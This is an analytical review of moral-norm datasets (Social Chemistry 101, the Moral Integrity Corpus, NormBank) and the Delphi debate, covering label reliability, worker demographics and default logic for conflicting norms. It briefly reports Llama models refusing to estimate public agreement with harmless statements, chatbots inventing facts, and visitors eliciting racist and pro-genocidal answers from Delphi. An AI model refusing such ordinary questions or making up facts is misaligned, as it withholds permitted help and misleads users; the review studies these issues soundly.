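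They take the spread as a sign that morality and cultural pressure differ, which is surely true, but part of the spread probably comes from the middle value of the judgment scale. Reporting child abuse counts as a neutral act under strong pressure only because a worker had to choose between "expected/OK" and "good" for something people regard as a duty.

### Legality and cultural pressure

Forbes and colleagues intend the legality field to capture prescriptive norms, or what one ought to do, and the cultural pressure field to capture descriptive norms, or what one is socially influenced to do.

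Social psychologists usually divide norms differently. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) defines descriptive norms as what most people do and injunctive norms as what most people approve or disapprove of. Injunctive norms influence behavior through the promise of social sanctions.

Disapproval of an act and the sight of other people doing it can influence behavior in opposite directions. In one of Cialdini and colleagues' experiments, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windshield wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the parking garage beforehand or strewn it with litter. In the clean garage, 11% of visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 41% in the littered one. When visitors had just watched someone else drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, the figures were 6%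 in the clean garage and 54% in the littered one. Disapproval of littering was presumably equally common in both garages, so the difference came from what other people seemed to do.

Cultural pressure is injunctive by this distinction because it concerns approval. The instructions explain its values by whether the culture "frowns upon" an action or "encourages" it. Forsyth (1994), in *Norms*, likewise contrasts social norms with statistical ones and names pressure among the ways people punish violators. One Social Chemistry record assigns strong pressure against putting on too much weight, although many people do it.

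The question workers answer about cultural pressure doesn't mention what other people do, and neither does any other field. In Bicchieri's terms, the record covers beliefs about what others approve of but leaves out beliefs about how they will behave, and her explanation of why people comply needs both. A user who treats cultural pressure as a descriptive norm, and expects it to predict how common an action is, will often be wrong. Forbes and colleagues' reading does have some support, because seeing how other people behave influences us, as the parking garage shows, and specialists disagree about the terms. Hechter finds two definitions of social norms in the literature, one that requires a sense of "ought" and a looser one that requires only regular behavior.

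Legality is an equally poor proxy for what one ought to do. A worker labelled being unfaithful to your partner and then lying about it as legal, but it is also judged bad, with over 90% agreement. Forbes and colleagues' schema can record this combination because legality and judgment are separate fields, so it seems odd to make legality the prescriptive one.

The three answers also don't cover acts that the law requires. In deontic logic, one could identify such an act by checking whether omitting it is impermissible. But a record about paying taxes has no link to a record about not paying them, and the second record may not exist.

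The workers who assigned the legality labels are not lawyers. Forbes and colleagues describe these labels as usually straightforward, but one worker labelled destroying someone else's house as legal, while also marking it as very bad and under strong cultural pressure against. Other answers depend on place and time. The dataset includes the rule "You shouldn't smoke weed", and cannabis was legal in some US states and illegal in others when the workers labelled the rules, between November 2019 and May 2020. The question is about the law where the worker lives, but the public records don't include the worker's location.

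### Fifty workers on each of 400 rules

Most rules were labeled by only one worker, so the labels may depend on who that worker was. The 137 workers in the pool had all passed a quiz and a review of their first rules. In self-reports, 55% were women, 89% were white and 7% Black, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues collected labels from 50 workers for each of 400 rules (100 from each source of situations) and tested whether the workers' backgrounds predicted their answers.

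The table shows the coefficients. A positive number means the group chose higher agreement, more pressure in favor or a better judgment, and a dash means no significant effect.

| Worker's background | Agreement with the rule | Agreement with the judgment | Cultural pressure | Social judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.070 | 0.104 | – | – |
| More urban area | 0.065 | 0.085 | – | – |
| Larger household | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | – |
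| More Democratic state | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
| More education | 0.022 | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
| Higher income | −0.027 | – | – | – |

Age and social class had no significant effects in these results, although the paper's text mentions slightly better judgments from women and younger workers.

These effects are small. Each coefficient gives the change for one standard deviation of the background variable. If the answers kept their 0-to-4 coding, women estimated agreement with a judgment about 0.2 of a step higher than men did, where one step is the difference between "about 50%" and "about 75–90%".

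Social judgment hardly varies with workers' backgrounds, which is reassuring because workers are only supposed to transcribe what the rule meant. The agreement fields vary most, as one might expect if people estimate public opinion partly from their own circle. Cultural pressure varies surprisingly little, given that workers answer that question from their own feelings. Only the politics of their state made a difference, and it was tiny. People in different groups may feel much the same pressures, or the pool of workers, which was 89% white and almost entirely American, may have been too uniform to reveal the differences.

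### Comparing language models with the same workers

Galarnyk and colleagues used the same 400 rules to find out whose sense of public opinion language models share. They obtained the workers' demographic data from Forbes and counted 100 people who had supplied the labels. They then asked eleven models the question about agreement with the rule in three versions: with only the answer options, with a short description of each option, and with the descriptions in a table. The models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, were current in August 2024 and are now well out of date.

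For each rule, Galarnyk and colleagues measured how many steps the model's answer was from the most common human answer:

distance = |most common human answer − model's answer|

The distance runs from 0 to 4, and a refusal counts as 4. With the table, the two closest models were Snowflake's Arctic, with average distances of 0.46 to 0.58 depending on the source of the situations, and the largest Llama 3.1, with 0.48 to 0.66. The wording mattered a great deal. The smallest Llama's distance was about 0.8 with the bare options and about 2.5 with descriptions. It also refused 20 of the 400 bare questions. Even the largest Llama refused to estimate how many people agree that "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations".

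To compare groups, Galarnyk and colleagues repeated the calculation with each group's most common answer. They conclude that the models align best with younger and wealthier adults. Nine of the eleven models were closest to workers aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight were closest to people with incomes of $75,000 to $100,000. All eleven were closest to people who had never married and to people without children. On gender, the models split six to five.

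The result for age is fairly consistent, but the result for income is less reliable. The three remaining models, including GPT-4o, were closest to the poorest group, with incomes under $30,000. Only 15 of the 100 workers were in the $75,000 to $100,000 bracket. Since each rule went to half of the workers, that bracket's "most common answer" typically comes from seven or eight people, and one person can easily change it.

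It is also unclear how much the models' predictions depend on the individual rule. Most rules of thumb are popular, because workers were asked to write down the basics. Of the first hundred records in the Hugging Face copy, 86 are labeled with agreement of about 75–90% or higher. A program that always answered "about 75–90%" would be less than half a step from the hundred labels on average. The best models did no better on the 400 rules. The comparison is rough, because the hundred records are different rules with one label each, but a short distance may mostly reflect a learned tendency to predict high agreement.

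The study's most worrying result is the human workers' Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, compared with 0.109 to 0.155 for the models. An alpha of 0 means that people agree no more than chance would predict. The workers' exact figure can't be right if every rule had 50 answers, because the minimum alpha would then be −1/49, or about −0.02, but some answers may have been missing. If the true value is near zero, knowing which rule a worker was looking at barely helps to predict the answer, and the single estimate of agreement attached to most of the 292,000 rules is mostly noise.

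## Labels for judging chatbot replies

A user of the Reddit forum r/AskReddit asked whether it is acceptable to discipline a stranger's child. A chatbot answered yes to the same question. A paid worker read the exchange, wrote the rule "Strangers do not have the authority to discipline other strangers' children" and labeled the reply as disagreeing with it.

This record comes from the Moral Integrity Corpus, in which Ziems and colleagues apply rules of thumb to dialogue instead of stories. Each rule is about a chatbot's reply to a question, whereas a rule in Social Chemistry 101 is about something a person did or felt. The Moral Integrity Corpus also leaves out Social Chemistry 101's labels for legality, cultural pressure and the people in the situation, and adds a label for whether the reply follows the rule.

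### Collecting questions, replies and rules

Ziems and colleagues began with nearly 5 million questions from r/AskReddit. They kept the 217,700 for which both the question and its top Reddit answer contained a strongly subjective word and a word from a dictionary of moral terms. They then put each question to three chatbots, all now long out of date. BlenderBot and DialoGPT were leading conversational systems at the time. GPT-Neo was a general language model, which they turned into a chatbot by presenting the question as part of a conversation between two named people.

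This gave 653,100 question-reply pairs, many of them vague or off-topic. The team dropped replies that contained no moral words and trained a classifier to find replies that were clear, relevant and open to moral judgment. Two workers labeled each of 1,000 pairs per chatbot as training data, and a reply counted as having moral content if either worker saw some. The classifier was fairly crude, with F1 scores for moral content between 0.56 and 0.63. About 93,500 pairs remained after filtering, more than half of them from GPT-Neo, and workers annotated a random 38,000.

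For every pair, three workers independently wrote one rule each and labeled their own rule. They could search Social Chemistry 101 for examples while they wrote. This produced 114,000 sets of labels but only 99,000 distinct rules, because workers sometimes used the same wording.

The 186 workers all lived in the United States and had passed a quiz and a practice round, in which one of the researchers sent them corrections. In the main round the researcher checked only the rules, reasoning that people who wrote good rules generally labeled them sensibly too.

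### Five fields

| Field | Question | Possible answers | The stranger's child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply alignment | Does the reply agree with your rule? | agree; disagree; neither | disagree |
| Global consensus | What percentage of people globally agree with your rule? | nobody (under 1%); rare (about 5–25%); controversial (about 50%); most (about 75–90%); all (over 99%) | controversial |
| Violation severity | How serious is it when someone does not follow the rule? | 1 (fine); 2 (unwise); 3 (bad); 4 (horrible); 5 (worst) | 3 |
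| Moral foundations | Which foundations fit your rule? | any of care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, or none | authority |
| Revised answer | How would you answer, neutrally or in line with your rule? | free text | "I don't think it's okay to discipline stranger's children." |

The consensus question is harder than its counterpart in Social Chemistry because it asks American workers to estimate the opinion of the whole world. Its top answer is also "over 99%" instead of "over 90%", so a worker who thinks 95% of people agree has no good option.

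The violation severity label partly fixes a problem with Social Chemistry's social judgment field, whose middle value covered both what people expect and what they merely allow. One worker wrote "It is good to be involved in a community of faith" and gave it a severity of 1, which shows that the rule recommends involvement without requiring it.

The severity question is harder to apply to permissions, because it is unclear what it means not to follow one. Someone who declines drugs, for example, doesn't violate "It's okay to try recreational drugs." The worker who wrote "People should have the right to voluntarily end their own life" chose a severity of 3, presumably for denying people that right, but the wording of the question doesn't make this explicit.

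Workers can use the sixth moral foundation, liberty, to label complaints about control, which had ended up under authority in Social Chemistry. In the quiz, for example, the correct label for "It is unacceptable to force your spouse to change their religion" is liberty. Less obviously, the correct label for lying is loyalty, and the correct label for sharing medical information without permission is authority. Since Ziems and colleagues marked such answers right or wrong, filling in this field is closer to applying a guideline than to giving one's own view.

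They added the revised answer so that a future moderation system could suggest something better instead of only blocking a bad reply.

### One reply, four rules

To show how rules can conflict, Ziems and colleagues use a chatbot that somebody asked whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally. It replied that it smokes to relax and that this helps its anxiety. They list four rules, one more than a real pair would get:

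| Rule | Does the reply follow it? | Moral foundation |
|---|---|---|
| It is bad to use harmful substances | no | care |
| It's okay to try recreational drugs | yes | liberty |
| Breaking the law is wrong | no | authority |
| You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works | yes | care and liberty |

The second column, the alignment field, is the corpus's main advance over Social Chemistry. In Social Chemistry, a program has to infer from two other fields whether somebody broke a rule, and negated actions can cause errors. The alignment field records directly whether a reply breaks the rule, however the worker phrased the rule, so a user can look up, for example, all the replies that break a rule about authority.

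But a person did all the reasoning behind that link, and the record leaves it out. The reply never mentions the law, and it breaks the third rule only because the question contained the word "illegally". It breaks the first rule only if marijuana is harmful, and it falls under the fourth only if marijuana relieves anxiety. Two people could accept all four rules and still disagree about the reply because they disagree about the drug's effects, and no field would show that their dispute was about facts.

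Alignment covers different kinds of fault. One chatbot broke a rule by saying it would do something wrong, namely kill the love of its life for a million dollars. Another was asked why so many horror films start with a family moving house, and it replied that most horror films are based on a true story. The worker's rule was "It is unhelpful to make up facts", which the chatbot broke by giving that reply. The difference is important because a chatbot can't commit murder but can easily mislead people.

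Keeping the question next to the reply improves coverage. "I discovered how much I love my sister" sounds sweet on its own, but not as an answer to a question about the speaker's latest romantic interest. Another problem is that some questions invite a violation. One in the corpus asks which family member you would kill if you had to, and Ziems and colleagues note that any complete answer breaks a moral rule. Only a neutral answer avoids this, and the revised answer field allows one.

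### Severity and consensus as priorities

No field records an overall verdict on the marijuana reply. The reply breaks two rules and follows two, and a logic for conflicting norms would need a ranking of them. Severity and consensus seem like natural bases for that ranking. The labels in this table are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Followed? | Severity | Consensus (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
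| Harmful substances | no | 3 | 4 |
| Recreational drugs | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Breaking the law | no | 2 | 4 |
| Medical treatment | yes | 4 | 3 |

The verdict on the reply depends on the formula used to combine the labels, and the labels don't specify which formula to use. If the most severe rule decides, the reply is fine, because that rule is the one about medical treatment. If the most popular rule decides, the reply is wrong. Adding up the severities gives a tie, with 3 + 2 = 5 for the broken rules and 1 + 4 = 5 for the others. Multiplying each severity by its consensus before adding makes the reply wrong, by 20 to 15.

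The problem is worse for a real pair, which has only three rules, because the verdict would depend on which three people happened to pick up the task. When the severities are summed with one of the four rules left out, the reply is wrong by 5 to 1 without the rule about medical treatment and by 5 to 4 without the one about recreational drugs. It is fine by 5 to 2 without the rule about harmful substances and by 5 to 3 without the one about the law.

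A deeper problem with using severity this way is that the worker rates how bad it is to break the rule in general, while a priority rule requires the severity of the specific violation. For example, "Breaking the law is wrong" applies to both jaywalking and murder.

Permissions also cause problems when judging replies. If the chatbot had said that it never uses marijuana, it would have broken none of the four rules, because being allowed to use a drug doesn't oblige anyone to use it. A system that only penalized broken rules would therefore always push a chatbot toward abstinence, no matter how many people wrote rules permitting marijuana use.

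Severity can still help decide between conflicting rules when their ratings are far apart. Two of the corpus's worked examples are the rule against killing your significant other, with a severity of 5, and the rule against making up facts, with a severity of 1. Anyone who could prevent a killing by making something up should do so, which matches the order of the severity ratings. Consensus doesn't help here because it is over 99% for both rules.

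### How reliable the labels are

Ziems and colleagues had new annotators label the rules out of context, with three people for each rule. The first two columns of figures are theirs.

| Label | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation, averaged ratings | Implied value for one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Consensus | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Severity | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
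| Care | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Fairness | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Liberty | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Sanctity | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

They describe the intraclass correlations, which run from 0.42 to 0.72, as fair to moderate. However, they use a version of the statistic that measures the reliability of an average over several raters. Each rule in the corpus carries the labels of one person, its author, so the reliability of a single rating is more relevant. With three raters, the standard conversion is

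single = average / (3 − 2 × average)

For loyalty this gives 0.72 / (3 − 1.44), or 0.46, which equals its alpha. The results for the other five foundations are within 0.01 of their alphas. The two statistics therefore agree, and the intraclass correlation is higher mainly because it describes the combined ratings of three people instead of one person's.

Consensus and severity don't fit this pattern, since their alphas are far below the converted values. Ziems and colleagues expected low alphas because people may use a five-point scale differently, so that one person's "bad" is another's "horrible". This is plausible, but such differences should also lower this version of the intraclass correlation. Perhaps their alpha treated any mismatch as complete disagreement, so that "bad" against "horrible" counted as much as "fine" against "worst".

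The two labels one would want for ranking rules are among the least reliable. In a separate test of human performance, people's severity ratings correlated at only 0.30 with those in the corpus. The mean squared error was 2.32, a typical miss of about one and a half steps, and in the marijuana example a difference of one step is enough to break the tie.

Ziems and colleagues also asked the workers about their politics. About 25% leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations. If workers picked pairs at random, about 47% of pairs (0.78³) would have no rule written by a conservative. On a short moral questionnaire, the liberal workers put more weight on care and fairness than on the other moral foundations, while the conservative workers valued all the foundations more evenly.

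It is hard to say how much this shaped the corpus. Ziems, Yu and colleagues report in the project's online repository, *The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC)*, that 51% of the annotations involve care and only 11% sanctity. One might expect this from a liberal group, but fairness, at 21%, is barely ahead of loyalty, at 19%. The choice of questions probably mattered too.

### The dispute over moral verdicts

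In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that answers a short description of an act with a judgment such as "it's wrong". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training data as 1.7 million judgments, about 1.5 million of them derived from Social Chemistry 101. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got racist and pro-genocidal answers from it. Delphi also answered that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

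*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) identifies a problem beyond Delphi's silly answers. Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, but the paper argues that a descriptive project would survey different populations and report what each thinks. It argues that a machine that tells people a new act is wrong is prescribing, whatever its makers intend.

They also objected to treating the average judgment as the correct one. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can come close because the ox has a measurable weight, but they argued that morality has no such measurable answer and that majorities can be badly wrong. Their example is prejudice against Roma, which most people in some parts of Europe share and a model trained on popular opinion could learn.

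The last objection Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) raise in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* is about accountability. A crowd worker can defend a judgment or take it back, but nobody in particular holds the view a model outputs, so there is no one to argue with. They conclude that automating ethical decisions shuts down the debate on which ethics depends.

Ziems and colleagues cite and answer the 2021 critique. They intend their rules as separate intuitions that help explain the assumptions behind a chatbot's reply, not as a single ethical system. The consensus and severity fields mark these intuitions as subjective. Experts can handle moderation later.

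A statement of intent can't settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues have made similar ones about Delphi, writing that it is not ready to be an authoritative guide to ethical decisions. The corpus's format is a better defense, and on this point it is a successful reply to the critics. Someone who reads "Breaking the law is wrong" can reply that some laws are unjust, and may find a rule on the other side in the next record, whereas the answer "it's wrong" leaves little to argue with.

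The Moral Integrity Corpus is less convincing as a record of disagreement. Three workers who write three different rules may disagree, or they may just have noticed different things, as with the rules about harmful substances and the law. The consensus label is one person's guess about what everyone else thinks. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) measured disagreement more directly by collecting 625,000 community judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, or about 20 for each. A dataset that showed both how a community divides over a case, as *Scruples* does, and what reasons people might give, as the Moral Integrity Corpus does, would be a much stronger answer to Talat et al.

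The argument is weakest on how people will use the data. In their repository, Ziems and colleagues suggest training systems to demote replies that fall into certain moral classes. A developer deciding whether to demote the marijuana reply has to make a moral judgment about which of the four rules matters most. Leaving that decision to experts at least makes somebody answerable for it, but the corpus includes no method for weighing the rules.

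Benchmarks also encourage researchers to treat labels as correct answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing tests mainly measure whether a model matches human judgments.

Delphi's makers have since built a version with an explicit weighing step. The system of Jiang and colleagues collects judgments on an act, on rewordings of it and on its parts, and adds others derived from moral principles such as "do not kill". It then looks for the best set of judgments to keep:

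maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgment *i*, and wᵢ is its weight, which is 3 for judgments on the whole act and its rewordings and 1 for judgments on its parts and those from the principles. For each pair of judgments that violates a logical constraint, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. A majority vote among the remaining judgments decides the outcome.

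This version did 3.7% better than the original on difficult questions that visitors had put to Delphi, and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. Critics can inspect its weights and object to them, which was impossible with the original. But Jiang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best in tests, and for the difficult questions they treated the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer.

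## Settings, roles and attributes as conditions on a norm

Delphi, the model that judged short descriptions of acts, labeled it inappropriate to breathe heavily or to ask someone questions about their sex life. Ziems and colleagues answer that athletes on a running track breathe heavily and that doctors ask such questions at routine checkups. They argue that models like Delphi default to the most typical context when a question doesn't supply one.

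NormBank is their attempt to record the contexts, so that "at 5am" becomes a time of day and "minors" an age bracket.

### Social life as a performance

The slots belong to a taxonomy called SCENE, short for Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette. Ziems and colleagues base it on sociologist Erving Goffman's 1959 account, which compares people to actors trying to keep up a performance for an audience. Each person plays a role in some setting, and a script determines which behaviors look in character. Attributes such as age and gender matter too. Drinking coffee is in character for a customer in a cafe, but not for a barista on duty or a child in a classroom.

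| Part of SCENE | Examples | Where the list came from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | elevator, bus, amusement park | ConceptNet and MovieGraphs | 129 |
| Environment | time of day, noise, weather, country | research literature and workers' feedback | 404 constraints |
| Roles | waiter, customer | GPT-3 | 928 |
| Attributes | age bracket, religion, diet | research literature | 578 constraints |
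| Behaviors | drink alcohol, talk loudly | GPT-3 | about 113 per setting |

Ziems and colleagues took 80 settings from ConceptNet, a database of everyday words and their relations, using the entries it classifies as places, locations or areas. They took another 255 from the scene labels in MovieGraphs, a collection of annotated movie clips. They don't explain how they reduced these to 129, but presumably they merged duplicates and dropped unsuitable places.

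To collect roles, the researchers gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, the beginning of a list, such as "Some roles at a casino:", and let it continue. To collect behaviors, they asked it for things a person would do in a setting. Some prompts asked for things a person would never do, or added an attribute of the person, which produced less ordinary answers. The prompts produced an average of 777 behaviors per setting, which the researchers cut to 113 by filtering with a program and by hand.

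One of NormBank's filters deleted negating words such as "not", "refuse to" and "fail to". Its behaviors are therefore mostly phrased in the affirmative, unlike Social Chemistry's "avoiding" actions. A few omissions remain because the verb itself expresses them, as in "skip school".

The environment list draws on research into how surroundings affect people, such as studies of lighting and crowding. Its countries are the 195 member and observer states of the United Nations. After feedback from workers, Ziems and colleagues added a group of restrictions, such as a place being adults-only. The attributes include demographic categories, temporary states such as "dizzy", and lasting traits such as "blonde".

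Workers can attach conditions to the PERSON who acts and to an OTHER person, but no separate field records whether an audience, in Goffman's sense, is watching.

### Building a norm from conditions

A worker starts from a setting and a behavior, such as a dentist's office and "spit". The worker describes when the behavior would be expected, then when it would be okay, then when it would be unexpected. Each condition has four parts: a category (attribute), a name (PERSON's age bracket), a relation (is or is not) and a value (adult). Workers pick these from drop-down menus or type their own. They join conditions with AND and can add alternative sets of conditions with OR.

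One worker's answer for spitting, written as a formula with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", is:

unexpected(spit) if role = dentist ∨ (role = patient ∧ behavior = checking in)

A patient rinsing after a filling satisfies neither alternative, so this norm doesn't apply. In the released data, each alternative is a separate record with its own list of conditions joined by AND.

Each norm label has two definitions. "Expected" means that duty requires the behavior or that people anticipate it with high probability. "Okay" means that the behavior is permitted or moderately probable, and "unexpected" means that it is forbidden, stigmatized, taboo or very improbable.

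Unlike Social Chemistry's middle value, the labels separate "expected" from "okay". But they merge what people ought to do with what they usually do, which Cialdini and colleagues' littering experiments had kept apart. For example, one record labels the president entering the presidential bedroom as expected, although this is not a duty. Another labels eating with your hands in an arena as unexpected if you are not alive. This is accurate as a prediction, but the released files name the label "taboo", which implies a violation where there is none.

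Before starting, workers had to answer at least five of six quiz questions correctly. One asked whether a behavior can be both expected and okay under the same conditions, and the correct answer was no. "Okay" therefore corresponds to "optional" in Olson and colleagues' system, whereas in ordinary speech anything you must do is also okay to do.

Two other questions tested AND and OR. Workers read that Judaism, Hinduism, veganism and vegetarianism all rule out shellfish, and then had to say when eating shrimp in a restaurant is unexpected. Joining the four with AND is wrong, because it describes only a Jewish Hindu who is both vegan and vegetarian. The conditions for "okay" do need AND, since the diner must belong to none of the groups:

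¬(J ∨ H ∨ V ∨ G) = ¬J ∧ ¬H ∧ ¬V ∧ ¬G

The premises are crude, since many Hindus eat shrimp, but the logic is right.

Workers who passed went on to a practice round, where Ziems and colleagues wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 submissions. Workers got access to the full task after three good submissions. Median pay was $30 an hour, including a bonus for each additional constraint.

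### What the lists cover

The finished dataset has 155,423 norms and 408,407 constraints, an average of 2.63 per norm. Ziems and colleagues count 70,215 distinct situations, so workers often applied the same set of conditions to more than one behavior.

Overall, 69% of the values were ready-made, but the share varied by category. Workers typed their own value for 59% of the constraints about what else the person is doing, 33% of those about attributes, 27% of those about the environment and 9% of those about roles. Ziems and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 did well at listing roles. It probably did, though people also tend to choose from a list when they are given one.

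A constraint can be among the 94% that fit the taxonomy and still have little structure. For example, a record about selling snacks at an athletic field uses an ordinary attribute slot, "PERSON's condition or state", but fills it with a whole clause about setting up a booth without the owner's permission. A value like this can express nearly anything a sentence can, but a program can't do much more with it than with a sentence.

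Workers can also express the same condition in different ways. One record about alcohol requires an age bracket "over '21'", while another uses "is not" to exclude "21 or older". A program has to identify both as references to the American drinking age and detect that the first, read literally, leaves out people who are exactly 21.

Exceptions make the lists long. According to one record, going for a walk on a country road is okay if the person isn't naked and has none of nine medical conditions. These include a broken leg, malaria and Ebola, but not cholera or a sprained ankle. A default with an open-ended exception ("unless you are too ill") would be shorter and cover more, but the format doesn't support one. The bonus for each extra constraint may also have encouraged such lists.

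Ziems and colleagues acknowledged that sets of constraints can become unwieldy, that the logic may be too hard for a worker to formulate, and that some roles and behaviors are hard to describe briefly. They also worried that long lists might not fit into a language model's input, which is less of a problem now that models accept much longer texts.

### The waiter's soda

The most important example in the NormBank paper is soda, which is okay for a waiter and okay while working, but not okay for a waiter who is working. An annotator can easily write the combination: PERSON's role is "waiter" AND PERSON's behavior is "working". Comparing the waiter with two other people, in the invented second and third rows, shows why nobody can calculate the combination's label from the labels of its two parts.

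| Role | Soda, given the role | Soda, given that the person is working | Soda, given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | okay | okay | unexpected |
| Office clerk | okay | okay | okay |
| Soda taster | okay | okay | expected |

The separate labels do not determine the combined label, because here "okay" and "okay" give all three possible results.

The general norms do not determine whether a waiter at work may have a soda, because each summarizes a different and larger group of cases. Suppose waiters want a soda on 1,000 occasions, and having one is fine except on the 300 when they are on duty. Soda is then okay for waiters 70% of the time. Suppose also that people at work want a soda on 10,000 occasions, and having one is fine except on those same 300. Soda is then okay at work 97% of the time. Both generalizations are true, even though soda is never okay for waiters at work.

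People who know restaurants can work out the norm for working waiters because they know the reason for it, presumably that customers are watching and waiting to be served. They would extend the norm to a flight attendant in the aisle and relax it for a waiter in the kitchen. NormBank has no field for the reason, so each of these cases needs its own record.

The general norms have to be defeasible, or they would also make the soda okay for a waiter on duty. Ziems and colleagues share this view of norms with Blass and Horswill, who in *Implementing Injunctive Social Norms Using Defeasible Reasoning* (2015) explored having video game characters reason this way when they choose what to do.

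### Letting the more specific rule win

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, is a standard way to handle such rules. Rintanen (2011), in *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics*, writes a default in the form

condition : assumption / conclusion

A reasoner who has established the condition may draw the conclusion as long as nothing contradicts the assumption. Let *w* stand for "is a waiter", *k* for "is working" and *s* for "soda is okay". The three norms become:

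1. w : s / s
2. k : s / s
3. w ∧ k : ¬s / ¬s

For a waiter who is working, the conditions of all three defaults hold, and the result depends on which one the reasoner applies first. Applying the first or second gives *s* and blocks the third, while applying the third gives ¬*s* and blocks the other two. Each stable set of conclusions is an extension in default logic, and this case has two.

A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension and so reaches no verdict on the soda, while a credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, prefer credulous reasoning for norms because cautious reasoning would discard too many obligations. Here, though, a credulous reasoner could justify either verdict.

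The usual remedy is to give the more specific rule priority. With the third default ranked above the others, only the extension with ¬*s* remains. Rintanen gives a similar example in which men usually like rock and roll but priests don't. The rule about priests should take priority for a male priest.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* calls specificity one of the least controversial demands on default reasoning, but adds that the most obvious encoding of the rules in default logic doesn't satisfy it. Somebody has to arrange it. Instead of ranking the rules, one can write the exception into the general rule, as Piazza and Sabatini do for a religious duty that holds during prayer unless it is night. The first soda rule would become

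w : s ∧ ¬k / s

which no longer applies to a waiter who is known to be working. The second rule needs a matching exception for waiters. Every new exception then means editing older rules, and Olson and colleagues warn that long chains of such edits are hard to maintain.

Either way, workers still have to supply the third rule, and would have to anticipate a huge number of others like it. The environment and attribute lists alone contain 982 constraints, which form about 480,000 pairs. NormBank has about 14,500 combinations of setting and behavior, which makes about 7 billion cases before anyone adds a role or a third condition. Most of these pairs are impossible or irrelevant, but someone has to identify the relevant ones.

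A language model could suggest the missing rules, though its suggestions would need checking. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested models on norms for physical tasks such as tidying and serving, and found that even the strongest models struggled when norms were implicit or in conflict.

### Which rule is more specific?

NormBank makes some comparisons easy. If one record has all of another's constraints and more, it describes a narrower situation, so a program can determine that {waiter, working} is more specific than {waiter}. To make the same comparison in Social Chemistry 101, the program would first have to interpret two sentences.

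Other comparisons depend on what the values mean. "Toddler" is narrower than "child", but a program that only compares lists of constraints can't detect this. For this reason, Rintanen's example includes a separate rule that priests are men. Ziems and colleagues linked over 90% of the settings, roles, attributes and environmental conditions to ConceptNet, which could supply many of these relations. However, *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* describes the specificity principle as generally accepted but somewhat difficult to formalize, partly because one condition can be more specific than another only by default. For instance, most students are adults, but not all.

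Often neither of two conflicting rules is more specific than the other. One record might make drinking soda unexpected for a working waiter, while another makes it expected for a diabetic with low blood sugar. A working waiter who is diabetic and has low blood sugar meets both sets of conditions, and neither set contains the other. The waiter should obviously drink the soda. *Transforming Prioritized Defaults and Specificity into Parallel Defaults* (2013) lists emergencies among the grounds for giving one rule priority, along with the authority and reliability of a rule's source, but NormBank has no field for any of these.

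Olson and colleagues make a more basic objection, calling priority for the more specific norm a red herring. Suppose you must cook, but helping to cook is optional. Any form of cooking satisfies the first norm, so the two don't conflict, even though the second seems to override the first. In their calculus, when norms do conflict, the later statement overrides the earlier one.

This argument works for more and less specific behaviors, but the soda norms concern one behavior under different conditions. The calculus treats that as a direct conflict, so the later statement wins. If somebody first says that waiters may drink soda and later that working waiters may not, the ban stands. If the ban comes first, the later permission cancels it. That makes sense for a person who has changed their mind, but specificity is still a better guide than order for a dataset like NormBank, because a worker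 who adds a general permission probably doesn't mean to lift every earlier ban, and the released records have no dates.

An exception to one norm should also leave other norms in force. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) tests this on the rule against eating with one's fingers, which asparagus overrides. Other table manners still hold when asparagus is served, and eating asparagus with one's fingers is no worse than eating something else without using them. NormBank ensures the first of these results because each behavior has its own verdict, so an exception for soda can't affect the norm for water.

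The schema doesn't record whether an exception cancels a norm or only limits the damage from breaking it. In one record, a childcare worker at a gym who leaves the children unattended is expected to ask the front desk for help. Asking for help doesn't make it fine to leave the children, just as wrapping a blender in a towel doesn't make it polite to run it at 5am. But the schema puts "leave the children unattended" in the same kind of slot as any other condition and doesn't mark it as a lapse.

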